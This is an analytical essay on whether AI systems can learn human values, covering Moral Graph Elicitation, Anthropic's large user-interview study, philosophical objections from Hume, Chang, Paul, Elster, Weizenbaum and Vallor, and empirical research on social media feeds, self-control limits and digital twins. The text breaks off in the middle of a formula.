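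The chatbot then writes a values card, which has a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to. The participant can edit it until she is satisfied. If someone else has already produced a card that would direct people's attention to exactly the same things, she sees that card and says how well it represents her. Here are two cards that might come out of such interviews, the first from a man who likes his chatbot and the second from the woman:

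| | Undemanding company | A friend for tired nights |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Keep a lonely person company without asking anything of him | Help a lonely person turn to a friend without having to be good company |
| What to pay attention to | Moments when he can stop trying to be interesting; signs that he feels calmer than he did an hour ago | Friends who would be glad to hear from her even when she is dull; chances to ask how they are; signs that she needs sleep more than talk |

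The next step is to find out whether one card is wiser than the other. Under Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, a person considers a new value wiser in some context if she no longer needs the old one there once she has learned to choose by the new one. The new value might clarify what was important about the old one, or balance it against something else that matters.

To collect these judgements, GPT-4 writes a short story about a person who moves from one value to the other. In this case, a man talks to his chatbot every night because he thinks he is too tired to be good company. One evening he phones a friend anyway, says very little, and finds that she doesn't mind. He realises that he wanted to be with someone without making an effort, and that a friend can give him that too. Other participants read the story and say whether he became wiser. They can answer yes, no or not sure. If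 a majority say yes, the program adds a link:

Undemanding company → A friend for tired nights (when someone is lonely and worn out)

The words in brackets are the context, and the link applies only in that context. At three in the morning, with every friend asleep, undemanding company might still be the best value to follow. Some pairs of cards get no link. In the trial, participants agreed that a parent who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser, because both values aim at a sense of achievement. They did not think the same of a parent who moved from igniting curiosity to creating a healthy family environment, which is a different concern.

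The cards and links together form the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues used PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages, to find the leading card in each context. A card gets credit for each card it beats, and more credit if that card has beaten others. If a third card beat "A friend for tired nights", it would also benefit from the votes that put that card above "Undemanding company". A developer could then train a chatbot to follow the leading card for each situation. If a user was lonely and exhausted, the chatbot might ask whether there is anyone she could ring without having to be cheerful.

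### The trial with 500 Americans

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 people who matched the American population in age, sex and political affiliation. It took a typical participant 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a values card. After the researchers merged duplicates, the graph had 85 values and 100 links, and the judgements of which value was wiser formed only one small loop.

Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought the graph was fair. About 70% said they learned something about other people's values, and 75% said they gained respect for other participants. Klingefjord and colleagues also ran the voting method behind Collective Constitutional AI, in which members of the public vote on proposed rules for a chatbot. Their own method scored higher on every question they compared.

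Some evidence also suggests that the graph can pick up expertise without anyone naming experts beforehand. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations about the abortion question in which the participant said she had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among these participants, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in but fell slightly in a ranking by simple vote count. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one value on one question.

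The two 89% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. People answered just after a patient interviewer had helped them explain themselves, so the first figure shows that they recognised their cards. It does not show that the woman would get the same card next month or from a different interviewer, or that she would use it to make a choice at eleven at night. Some philosophers also think that putting a value into words partly changes it. If so, she might recognise a value she did not quite have before the interview.

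The second figure is harder to interpret because Klingefjord and colleagues describe it in two ways. In their main account, they showed each participant her own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, then asked whether hers had ended up in a fair position. Elsewhere they describe the figure as the share of people with a "less wise" card who endorsed the winning card over their own. That is a much stronger claim, because a person could accept that the vote was fair and still think the voters were wrong. Participants did not judge the whole graph under either description.

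The stories are a bigger worry, because GPT-4 wrote each one to make the change look like a gain in wisdom. A competent writer could surely do the same for the reverse change, with a story in which a man stops pestering his tired friends and finds that the chatbot gives him all the company he wants at that hour. If readers approved of that story as well, the link would reflect the storytelling more than anyone's values. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and say that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing half the participants the story in reverse would be a good start.

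A published transcript shows another difficulty. One participant answered the abortion question by saying that life is sacred to God and that abortion is murder. After several questions about her past, the chatbot offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that she could not encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow a false religion. The chatbot told her that the card was specific to her and would not guide conversations with everyone, although the exercise was meant to build a shared graph. She finally accepted it, "but only with fellow Christians".

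Klingefjord and colleagues present this conversation as a success, because the chatbot got past a slogan to something more personal. They also report that participants felt equally well represented however ideological their first messages were. But this woman's card omits both her reason, the sacredness of life, and the condition she insisted on. The leading card in that part of the graph, "Faith-anchored personal growth", emphasises a person's own relationship with her faith and conscience, which is quite different from what this woman said. The method failed to preserve a reason she had stated in her first message, although it is meant to keep reasons that a ranking would lose.

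Klingefjord and colleagues also had not yet trained a model on the graph, which is the step that matters most to a user. They therefore could not say whether people would like talking to such a model, or whether it would treat a lonely person any better. They note that all the participants were American, and that the best values for a human adviser may not be the best ones for a chatbot.

### Interviews with 80,508 Claude users

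*What 81,000 people want from AI*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, reports on a far larger set of interviews. For one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account for its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude. In all, 80,508 people from 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. The interviewer asked what they would want AI to do for them if they could wave a magic wand, whether AI had ever taken a step towards that, and how AI might develop in ways that went against their values. It then chose follow-up questions based on their answers.

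Claude also assigned each person's answer to the magic-wand question to one of nine categories. About 1% of people described no vision.

| What people most wanted from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Professional excellence: less routine work, more time for harder problems | 18.8% |
| Personal transformation: growth, health, emotional support, companionship | 13.7% |
| Life management: schedules, planning, less to keep in one's head | 13.5% |
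| Time freedom: more time for family, friends, hobbies and rest | 11.1% |
| Financial independence | 9.7% |
| Societal transformation: curing disease, reducing poverty | 9.4% |
| Entrepreneurship | 8.7% |
| Learning and growth | 8.4% |
| Creative expression | 5.6% |

Anthropic reports that many people first talked about productivity, then mentioned something else when the interviewer asked what it would make possible. Someone who wanted to automate emails turned out to want more time with family. An office worker in Colombia said that being more efficient had let them cook with their mother one Tuesday instead of finishing tasks. This is the study's best evidence for asking people about their reasons, because a log of their requests would show only the emails. But Anthropic doesn't report how many people's answers changed like this, and professional excellence was still the largest category.

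The follow-up questions may also have encouraged the move. One participant, a software developer, published his conversation under the title *anthropic research subject #80,508*. He wanted help with research, organising and planning, and the interviewer asked what having AI handle all that would free him up to do. The question implies that there is something better to do than the work, but what he wanted to do was more work. He wanted to be like the conductor of an orchestra, in control of a result he cared about, and he later asked why he should be in the conversation at all if he wasn't driving it. So the interviewer at least did not push everyone towards family and free time, and it drew out a reason that was missing from his original list of tasks.

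His answers also show how giving each person a single category loses information, since they could reasonably go under professional excellence, life management or creative expression. The lonely woman would be just as hard to place if she wanted AI to organise her week so that she could see her friend. The shares therefore don't measure how many people care about creativity or time with their families. The magic-wand question was also about AI, and a person who loves her children more than anything may still want help with spreadsheets. When Anthropic sorted people's worries, it allowed several labels per person and found an average of 2.3 each. Doing the same for their hopes would have given a fuller picture.

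Some people worried about becoming emotionally dependent on AI, which bears directly on the woman's evenings. About 16% of people mentioned emotional support as a benefit of AI and 12% mentioned emotional dependence as a harm, and those who valued the support were three times as likely to fear the dependence. A user in South Korea talked to Claude while a friendship was under strain, because Claude understood, and lost the friend. The user told the interviewer, "I should have talked with that friend, not you." A machine that had only observed the conversations with Claude might have recorded a growing preference for Claude.

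People chose whether to take part, and everyone invited already had a Claude account. Anthropic points out that these were active users who had found enough value in AI to keep using it, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. Someone who had deleted the app because it took up too much of her time would not have been invited. Anthropic rated 67% of participants as positive about AI overall. Nearly half came from North America or Western Europe, and only about 2,000 from sub-Saharan Africa. With 80,508 participants, the percentages are very precise, but only for the kind of people who agree to such an interview.

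Anthropic says its model, Claude, drafts the questions, conducts the interviews and helps to analyse them, while its researchers refine the questions and check the findings. In the software developer's transcript, Claude calls his comparison with a conductor "a powerful image" and then keeps using it in its questions. A human interviewer might do that too. But if Claude tends to interpret what people say as a certain kind of hope, it could encourage that hope in the interview and then find it again when sorting the answers.

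People were willing to criticise AI to an AI interviewer. About 19% said that it had not delivered what they wanted, 27% worried that it was unreliable, and 11% worried that it was too agreeable. The interviewer therefore probably did not just collect compliments, but this does not show that Claude put people's hopes in the right categories. To find out, human interviewers would have to ask some of the same people the same questions, and readers outside the company would have to sort the transcripts without seeing Claude's labels.

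## The case that no machine can settle what is worth valuing

Suppose human readers checked all 80,508 of Anthropic's interviews and found that Claude had understood everyone perfectly. Anthropic would know what its users hoped for, but not which of those hopes were worth having. Philosophers and computer scientists have given several reasons for thinking that no machine could settle that, however much it learned about people. Some of their arguments leave machines a much larger role than others do.

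### From facts to values

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, which came out in 1739 and 1740, the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morality kept moving from what is the case to what ought to be the case without explaining the step. His complaint leads to a short argument about machines:

1. A machine that learns from data about people learns facts about what they do, say and want.
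2. Such facts imply nothing about what people ought to want unless someone adds a premise about what is good or right.
3. So the data alone cannot tell the machine what people ought to want.

A machine might learn, for example, that people like the lonely woman are happier in weeks when they phone a friend. This implies that she ought to phone only if we also assume that she ought to do whatever makes her happier. The finding doesn't establish that assumption, and many people reject it. A nurse who would be happier in an easier job may still have good reason to stay where she is.

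Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns an earlier step, inferring what the woman wants from what she does. Hume's gap would remain even if everyone knew exactly what she wanted.

One reply is that a machine can describe people's values accurately without closing the gap, and whoever uses the description can supply the missing premise. Philosophers called naturalists dispute the gap itself, because they think facts about value are facts about the natural world. Some compare people with other living things and argue that if people need company as oaks need light, then evidence that the woman has no company is evidence that her life is going badly. Others suggest that goodness might turn out to be some natural property, much as water turned out to be H2O, which nobody could have worked out from the meaning of the word "water".

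If naturalists are right, a machine could in principle discover what is worth valuing. But that would require settling which natural facts matter, and naturalists disagree about whether they are facts about pleasure, satisfied desires or the development of human abilities. A machine that counted pleasure would rank a cheerful evening of videos above a difficult phone call with a friend in trouble. More data about either would not show whether pleasure was the right thing to count. So a company that claims to have learned what is good for its users has relied on somebody's moral theory, whether or not Hume was right.

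### Values that people make by choosing

If the argument from Hume is right, the data don't reveal what the woman should value, but there may already be an answer. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in many important choices there is no answer until the person creates one.

Suppose the woman's friend moves to another city and the woman could follow her. Moving would give her company, while staying would let her keep a job she is good at and a neighbourhood she knows. Neither option seems better overall, and the two don't seem equally good. Chang (2017) argues in *Hard Choices* that such choices can be hard even for someone who has all the information she needs.

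Chang tests this by slightly improving one option. If staying and moving were equally good, a small pay rise for staying would make staying better. But the woman may reasonably think that staying with the rise is still no better than moving. In that case the original options were not equally good, and neither was better. Chang says they are "on a par", which she considers a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equal. Options are on a par when they are very different in kind but roughly comparable in overall value.

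A reward function that gives each option a single number cannot represent this:

- R(stay with rise) > R(stay), because the rise is an improvement.
- R(stay) = R(move), because neither is better and two numbers must be equal if neither is larger.
- Therefore R(stay with rise) > R(move), which the woman denies.

Chang's account of what to do next is more controversial. The woman can commit to one option by putting herself behind some feature of it, such as being near her friend. Chang believes that this gives her a new reason to move. The woman can also drift, taking an option without standing behind it, perhaps because it is easiest. *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, gives Chang's example of choosing a partner. Someone who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with, but if she only drifts into living with him, he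 remains on a par with Tom and Dick.

If Chang is right, some of the woman's reasons do not exist until she commits, so a machine cannot find them in her past behaviour. Nobody else can commit for her either. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compared a machine that makes such choices to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, city and spouse. The choices may all be good, but the child becomes the person the parents had in mind.

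An engineer could reply that a machine can model all this by using several scoring rules and calling one option better only when it scores higher under every rule. Suppose one rule gives staying 5, staying with the rise 5.2 and moving 6, while another gives them 6, 6.2 and 5. Staying with the rise beats plain staying under both rules. Moving beats both versions of staying under the first rule but loses to both under the second, so the machine would not call it better or worse than either. This matches the woman's judgements. The machine might also predict from her earlier choices that she will commit to moving.

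Chang has an answer to each point. In *Human in the Loop!*, she discusses systems that already allow for uncertain or incomplete rankings, and says that a machine may then flip a coin. She thinks this is the wrong way to settle a hard choice, because the options differ in ways that matter. As for the prediction, the woman still has to commit herself, even if the machine knows that she will. If it hired the removal van based on its forecast, she could end up in the new city without having chosen to live there.

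Chang expects machines to make more decisions, and does not want to ban them from doing so. She proposes that engineers build machines that recognise hard choices and leave those choices to people.

Some other philosophers think that "better" is vague in hard choices, so any way of settling them will do, perhaps including the machine's. Chang also says that a person can undo a commitment a moment after making it, so it is unclear how strong a reason the woman's commitment would give her on her first lonely evening in the new city. But a more modest claim survives these objections. When nothing else favours one way of living over another, it matters that the person who has to live that way chooses it.

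Some choices also change the person who makes them. The philosopher L. A. Paul imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire, whose friends have all done it and love it. *Becoming a Vampire* points out that the friends now have the preferences of vampires, so it is hard to know what their enthusiasm should mean to a human. Paul (2019), in *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes what she cares about. Her main real-life example is having a first child.

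Suppose the woman is thinking of having a child on her own. A machine with records of millions of parents could show her how people like her usually respond. Paul agrees that she should take such evidence into account, but argues that it cannot show her what being a parent would be like for her. If she decided only on the statistics, she would leave out much of what she wanted to decide about.

Even a perfect prediction could not settle whether a woman should have a child if doing so would change the standards by which she judges her life. Suppose a machine correctly predicts that she would rate life with a child at 4 out of 10 by her present standards, and at 9 by the standards she would have afterwards. Without a child, she would keep her present standards and rate her life at 6. Having the child is worse by her present standards and better by her later ones, and the forecast does not determine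 which standards should count. Paul suggests that she ask herself whether she wants to discover who she would become. She can answer that from what she wants now, without pretending to know how it will turn out.

Charles Taylor, whose idea of strong evaluation underlies the values cards, thought that even describing oneself can cause this kind of change. In *Interpretation and the Sciences of Man* (1971), he argued that a person can be right or wrong about herself, but that coming to see herself clearly is also a moral change, so that "it changes the object known." The woman may say she doesn't phone because she is tired. If she comes to see that she resents her friend for never phoning first, her resentment will probably change somewhat.

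A machine could try to predict this as well, including the effect of its own words. But suppose it correctly predicted two possible outcomes. If it tells her that she is a private person who enjoys quiet evenings, she will settle into that life. If it tells her that she is a loyal friend who has fallen out of the habit, she will start phoning again. Either description would become accurate once she heard it, so accuracy alone would give the machine no way to choose between them.

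### Wants that shrink to fit

People sometimes stop wanting what they cannot get, like the fox in Aesop's fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster wrote about this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), and philosophers call the resulting wants adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen raised a similar problem about poverty. People who live with hardship for a long time may learn to want very little, so a measure that counts only satisfied wants can make their lives look better than they are.

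The argument against relying on machines rests on only two premises. People's wants depend partly on what they have been able to get, and a machine that learns those wants accurately will learn the ones shaped by hardship. If the machine then serves those wants, it may help keep people in that hardship.

Suppose all the woman's friends moved away five years ago and, as Schwartz would expect, she now says truthfully that she does not care much for company. The app has learned this, so it offers her more videos and never shows her the choir that meets down the road. An auditor who compared its records with her answers would find no mistake, and she would probably give the app a good rating.

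The best reply is that the machine should learn her informed wants, meaning what she would want if she knew about the alternatives and had a real chance of them. Its designers could test for these by arranging for her to have dinner with neighbours every week for three months, then seeing whether she wanted to continue. If she did, a lack of opportunity would plausibly explain her earlier indifference.

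But three months of dinners would change her, just as five years of videos did. The designers would have to say why her wants after the dinners should count for more. They might answer that people need company, or that people choose better when they have more options. Either answer brings in a standard from outside the data. Sen, for example, thought people should judge how well a life is going partly by what a person is really able to do and be.

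Outside standards can also be wrong. In a talk that accompanies *Becoming a Vampire*, Paul describes a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. If he doesn't want the implant, an engineer who can hear might assume he has only adapted to living without sound. He could answer that the engineer doesn't know what belonging to his community is worth. The data on his preference would be the same whichever of them was right.

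Elster distinguished people who lose a want without noticing from people who decide to want less, such as someone who chooses to live simply. Asking people for their reasons, as Moral Graph Elicitation does, should help tell these cases apart. It will not always work, because someone who has adapted without noticing can give sincere reasons for being content.

### Judgement and the past

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's statements back into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it and that some psychiatrists hoped to treat patients with such programs. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that a computer can calculate how best to reach a goal, but that wise judgement about human affairs depends on having lived a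 human life among other people. He concluded that people should not give computers tasks that demand wisdom, such as sentencing a criminal, even if computers could be made to perform them.

Weizenbaum was asking what computers ought to do, as well as what they can do. On what they can do, a defender of machines might say that people often learn about experiences they have never had. A judge who has never been poor can read about poverty and listen to poor people, and perhaps a machine can learn in a similar way. If it gave the same sentences as the wisest judges, it would be hard to show that its lack of a childhood had harmed anyone. But whether it ought to sentence people is a separate question, because a defendant may care about being sentenced by someone who knows what it is to be afraid, even if the sentence is the same.

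The philosopher Shannon Vallor, a former AI ethicist at Google, told the science magazine Nautilus about an argument with someone who leads work on artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do whatever human minds can do. Vallor said that justice has no mathematical solution because people's values and interests conflict and do not fit on a single scale. The other person replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math."

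Chang's work suggests that the lack of a common scale is not enough to support Vallor's argument. People can often compare things without a common unit. They can see, for example, that a lifetime's achievement does more for a person's well-being than a slice of apple pie. Vallor's stronger point is that justice requires people to deliberate, negotiate and appeal. If two neighbours quarrel over a fence, a machine might propose exactly the compromise they would have reached, but they would not yet have agreed to it.

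Vallor's best-known argument, from her book *The AI Mirror* (2024), is that today's AI systems learn from records of what people have said and done, and so reproduce the patterns and values in those records. "All an AI mirror can reflect is the past," she told the magazine New Humanist, while people now face problems that, in her view, call for new patterns. A review of the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review gives the example of a recruitment tool at Amazon. Amazon had hoped the tool would remove human bias from hiring, but scrapped it in 2018 because it was ranking women lower.

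The human record also contains dissent and reform. Vallor herself describes history as full of "resistance, reinvention, reimagining" as well as cruelty. A language model trained on everything people had written in English by 1780 could have produced a good speech against the slave trade, because its training data would have included attacks on the trade by Quakers and others. The data would also have included a great many works that defended slavery or took it for granted. Whether the model recommended abolition would depend on how its developers trained it, and on whether the people who rated its answers were slaveholders.

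A machine can reproduce dissent, and might combine old arguments into a new one, but it can't tell from the record which dissenters were right. The record contains abolitionists, but also people who campaigned against vaccination. In mathematics, a machine can find a new proof and check it. Nobody has a comparable procedure for checking a new moral claim, so the comparison with mathematics doesn't help the person who argued with Vallor.

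People also learn their values from the past, and most people in 1780 did not become abolitionists. A critical review in the magazine Comment notes that Vallor distinguishes between learning from experience and merely repeating it, but never says how to tell them apart. Without that explanation, her argument gives people a reason to distrust a machine's moral conservatism but does not show that their own judgement will be less conservative.

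### When people prefer the machine's advice

Some experiments seem to count against this argument, because people often rate a machine's moral advice above a human's. In the first part of the best-known study, which Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues published in 2025, people rated a GPT model's explanations of moral judgements as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary participants. The Decoder notes in *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* that the differences were small.

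The second part used a more demanding comparison, with the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column. Dillion and colleagues had 900 people rate advice on 50 ethical dilemmas, some of it from Appiah and some from GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. According to Scientific American, which reported the study before peer review, the researchers concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

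The result is good evidence that many people would find GPT-4o's advice at least as appealing as a respected columnist's, and newer models may well do better. But The Decoder's headline goes further than the evidence, since the study compared the model with one expert and measured what readers thought of the advice. People could tell that Wiener's checkers program had overtaken its programmer because it beat him, but Dillion and colleagues' study had no comparable test of whose advice was better.

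Those opinions are some evidence, because people can recognise good advice that they could not have written, but people can also mistake fluent writing for good judgement. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher than the human ones. A reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, points out that the human answers came from undergraduates, and attributes the model's advantage to its style.

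*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* describes a pilot study that tried to control for style by giving GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. People with experience of ethical decisions then compared its advice with his on dilemmas from the column and found no significant difference in usefulness. The result is impressive for GPT-4, but it gives no reason to treat the model as a higher authority than Appiah.

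Experts disagree, too. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The program needed one definite answer for each case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict what its trainer would say. Likewise, if GPT-4o had matched Appiah perfectly, that would have shown only that it could give the advice he gives, which other philosophers might think is wrong.

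Authority also requires more than good advice. Suppose GPT-4o and Appiah both told the woman to move to her friend's city, and both were right. She would still be the one who had to leave her job and live with the result, so neither would be entitled to hand in her notice for her. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* describes a compatible view, that AI advisors should help people examine their own assumptions rather than act as arbiters.

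Even that role carries a risk. Vallor argues that people acquire virtues by practising them, and that they may suffer "moral deskilling" if machines do their moral reasoning for them. If the woman asks a chatbot how to handle every quarrel with her friend, she may get excellent advice but become worse at handling quarrels herself. Dillion and colleagues' ratings could not have shown this effect because they covered only the quality of the advice.

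### What each argument rules out

The arguments leave different amounts of room for machines:

| Argument | Description and prediction | Advice | Final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hume's gap | Allowed | Allowed if someone supplies a premise about what is good | Ruled out if it rests on data alone |
| Commitment, transformative choice and self-description | Allowed, though a description may change the person | Allowed, and a machine should point out hard choices | Ruled out when the options are on a par or the choice would change her standards |
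| Adaptive preferences | Allowed, though an accurate record may hide deprivation | Ruled out if it treats present wants as the only standard | Ruled out on the same condition |
| Weizenbaum on judgement | Allowed | Doubtful where advice takes wisdom, as in therapy | Ruled out where the decision takes wisdom |
| Vallor's mirror | Allowed, but less reliable when circumstances are new | Allowed as an aid, with a risk of deskilling | Ruled out as a replacement for people's own deliberation |

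None of these arguments rules out a machine that describes what people value, which is all that many value-learning researchers are trying to build. Several would also apply to a human decision-maker. The woman's sister could not commit to a new city on her behalf, and a government with only survey data would also face Hume's gap. Weizenbaum's argument is the main exception, because the sister, unlike a machine, has lived a human life.

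## Whether behaviour shows what people value, and whether AI changes it

Whether a machine can describe people's values accurately is largely a factual question. Researchers have compared how people use social media with what they say they want from it, and checked models of particular people against those people's own answers. But even an accurate description would be a problem if the machine had helped create the values it described.

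### Posts people engage with and posts they want

The app on the lonely woman's phone treats every evening she spends on it as a sign that she wants more. Social media companies rank posts on a similar assumption. Their software predicts which posts a user will reply to, share or linger over, and puts those at the top. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people want the posts this method selects. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that Twitter's algorithm had picked and the ten latest from accounts the user followed. Participants read the two sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

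On average they rated the algorithm's tweets 0.06 standard deviations higher, a tiny difference. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings varied.) But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, and those tweets were much angrier than the ones from the accounts they followed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So the algorithm increased use of the site while showing political tweets that people said they wanted less.

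Someone who trusts revealed preferences could answer that, across all the tweets, people did slightly prefer the algorithm's selection. People may also be embarrassed to tell a researcher that they enjoy an angry tweet about the other party. And what they say they want is not always more admirable. Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each participant from the tweets that participant had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other party and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

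In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues looked for the cause of the mismatch on X (formerly Twitter). In September and October 2024, they gave 715 active American users a questionnaire based on a later, 19-value version of Schwartz's theory and compared each person's answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts from accounts people followed tended to reflect their values, but the algorithm was more likely to promote posts that went against those values. Replies seem to have been largely responsible. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts that clashed with their values, and the algorithm appeared to learn more from a reply than from more common kinds of engagement.

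This study shows that some kinds of behaviour are much better evidence of people's values than others. It doesn't show that a machine can't learn values from what people do, because following an account and replying to a post are both behaviour. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that the company had since given far more weight to replies to friends' posts, and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude. If his account is right, X improved its feed by changing its assumption about what a reply means. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that X could not have got that assumption from the replies alone.

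A company could also let people say which values they want their feeds to reflect. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, with experiments on 141 and 250 people. Participants set sliders for Schwartz's values, and software reordered their feeds to match. The new order was almost uncorrelated with the engagement-based one (0.06 on average, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse). People recognised the effect of their settings 72.6% of the time when they used one slider, but only 61.5% when they used several.

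Embarrassment is still a problem, because people may set the sliders to match how they would like to be seen. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to avoid this by asking 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 to design a news feed for an imaginary person. The participants chose more reliable sources than an engagement-based feed offered and found the result more satisfying. However, Kim and colleagues chose people whose behaviour already differed from their stated preferences, so the study can't show how common such gaps are. People may also be stricter about somebody else's reading than about their own.

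A better test is to give people a different feed. Northwestern (2026) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, to one of three feeds for eight weeks. One feed imitated the engagement-based ranking of the large platforms. The researchers found that a more diverse feed reduced people's exposure to toxic posts without making the platform less enjoyable. If engagement with toxic posts had shown that people wanted them, we would expect people to have enjoyed the platform less when they saw fewer of them.

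### Use that people would pay to prevent

The woman may enjoy her videos and still wish she watched fewer of them. Economists can test for this by offering people a way to restrain themselves. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their screen time. Some could also use it to set daily limits on social media. Limits took effect the day after people set them, and the phone blocked an app once the person reached its limit.

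Of the people given the option to limit their own app use, 89% set a limit. Over 12 weeks, the group with this option spent 22 minutes a day (16%) less on social media than the control group. On average, people would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Since the feature only stopped them from using apps they already had, this suggests that they expected to want the apps later and did not trust themselves to resist.

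Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. This figure depends on an economic model as well as the experiment, so it is less certain than the 16%. The excess also varied widely, from less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment may overstate how much limits help, because the researchers guided people through setting them. On the other hand, it took place before short videos became as common as they are now.

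A defender of revealed preference can accept all this, because setting a limit is also a choice. The experiment compares one revealed preference with another and doesn't show which should count for more. The defender can add that, even on the 31% estimate, more than two thirds of people's use isn't due to poor self-control. About 42% of participants did not want to change their phone use. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of overuse at roughly $20 billion a year for all American social media users. They also cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year in consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to people beyond what they pay for it.

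Those large estimates assume that everyone else is already using the platform. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues dropped that assumption in *Product market traps in social media* (2026). They first asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The students had a reason to answer honestly because they knew the researchers might later make some of them a real offer at a random price. The researchers then asked how much the students would need to be paid, or would pay, if other students at their university gave up the platform too.

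| Who gives up the platform for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The user alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The user, while the researchers also ask the other participants to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Every participant at the university, according to current users | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Every participant at the university, according to users and non-users together | Would pay $43 | Would pay $9 |

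The average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to quit. These answers are consistent because a student who quits alone misses what her friends are talking about, but she misses less if they quit too. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users why they stayed on a platform they wished would go away, 76% of Instagram users and 40% of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason.

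Here too, a defender of revealed preference can say that the students revealed both preferences in choices with money at stake. The $55 measures how much a student wants to be on TikTok while everyone else is there, so it would be a mistake to conclude from it that she is glad TikTok exists.

It is harder to say how many students feel this way. About 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on having it at their university for the next four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted a month's break from TikTok without wanting it gone for good. For Instagram, 46% put a negative value on the four weeks and 57% preferred a world without it. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, the app that Bursztyn and colleagues used for comparison, so the students were not simply objecting to phone apps in general. College students see unusually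 much of what their friends are doing, so the effect may be smaller among other adults.

If the woman's app is a feed that her friends also use, she might choose to limit her use of it tomorrow, and she might not want it if her friends left. The app's record of her evenings can't show whether either is true, but its designers could find out by offering her those choices.

### Predicting one person's answers

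A machine might avoid some of this ambiguity by learning enough about the woman to predict what she would say if asked. Researchers call a model of one particular person a digital twin. The best-known attempt to build them is Park and colleagues' 2024 paper, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and built a twin of each participant from the interviews. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and the researchers compared the twins' answers with the participants' own.

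The twins scored 85%, but that does not mean they got 85% of the answers right. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that people do not always repeat their own answers two weeks later, and that the score takes this into account:

score = (how often the twin matches the person) / (how often the person matches her own earlier answers)

For example, if the woman repeated 80% of her answers after two weeks and her twin matched 68% of all her answers, the twin would score 68/80, or 85%. A twin that scored 100% would match her answers as often as she repeated them.

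Twins given only demographic details, such as a person's age and sex, scored about 70%. Adding the two-hour interview raised the score by about 15 points, half the gap between the demographic twin's score and the person's own consistency. That is a real improvement, but a company that advertised the 85% without the 70% would mislead people about how much its model captures about each customer.

Simple baselines also do surprisingly well in newer work on groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) tests a small model that predicts how different groups of Europeans will answer surveys. It measures error by the total variation distance:

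TVD = ½ × Σ |predicted share − actual share|

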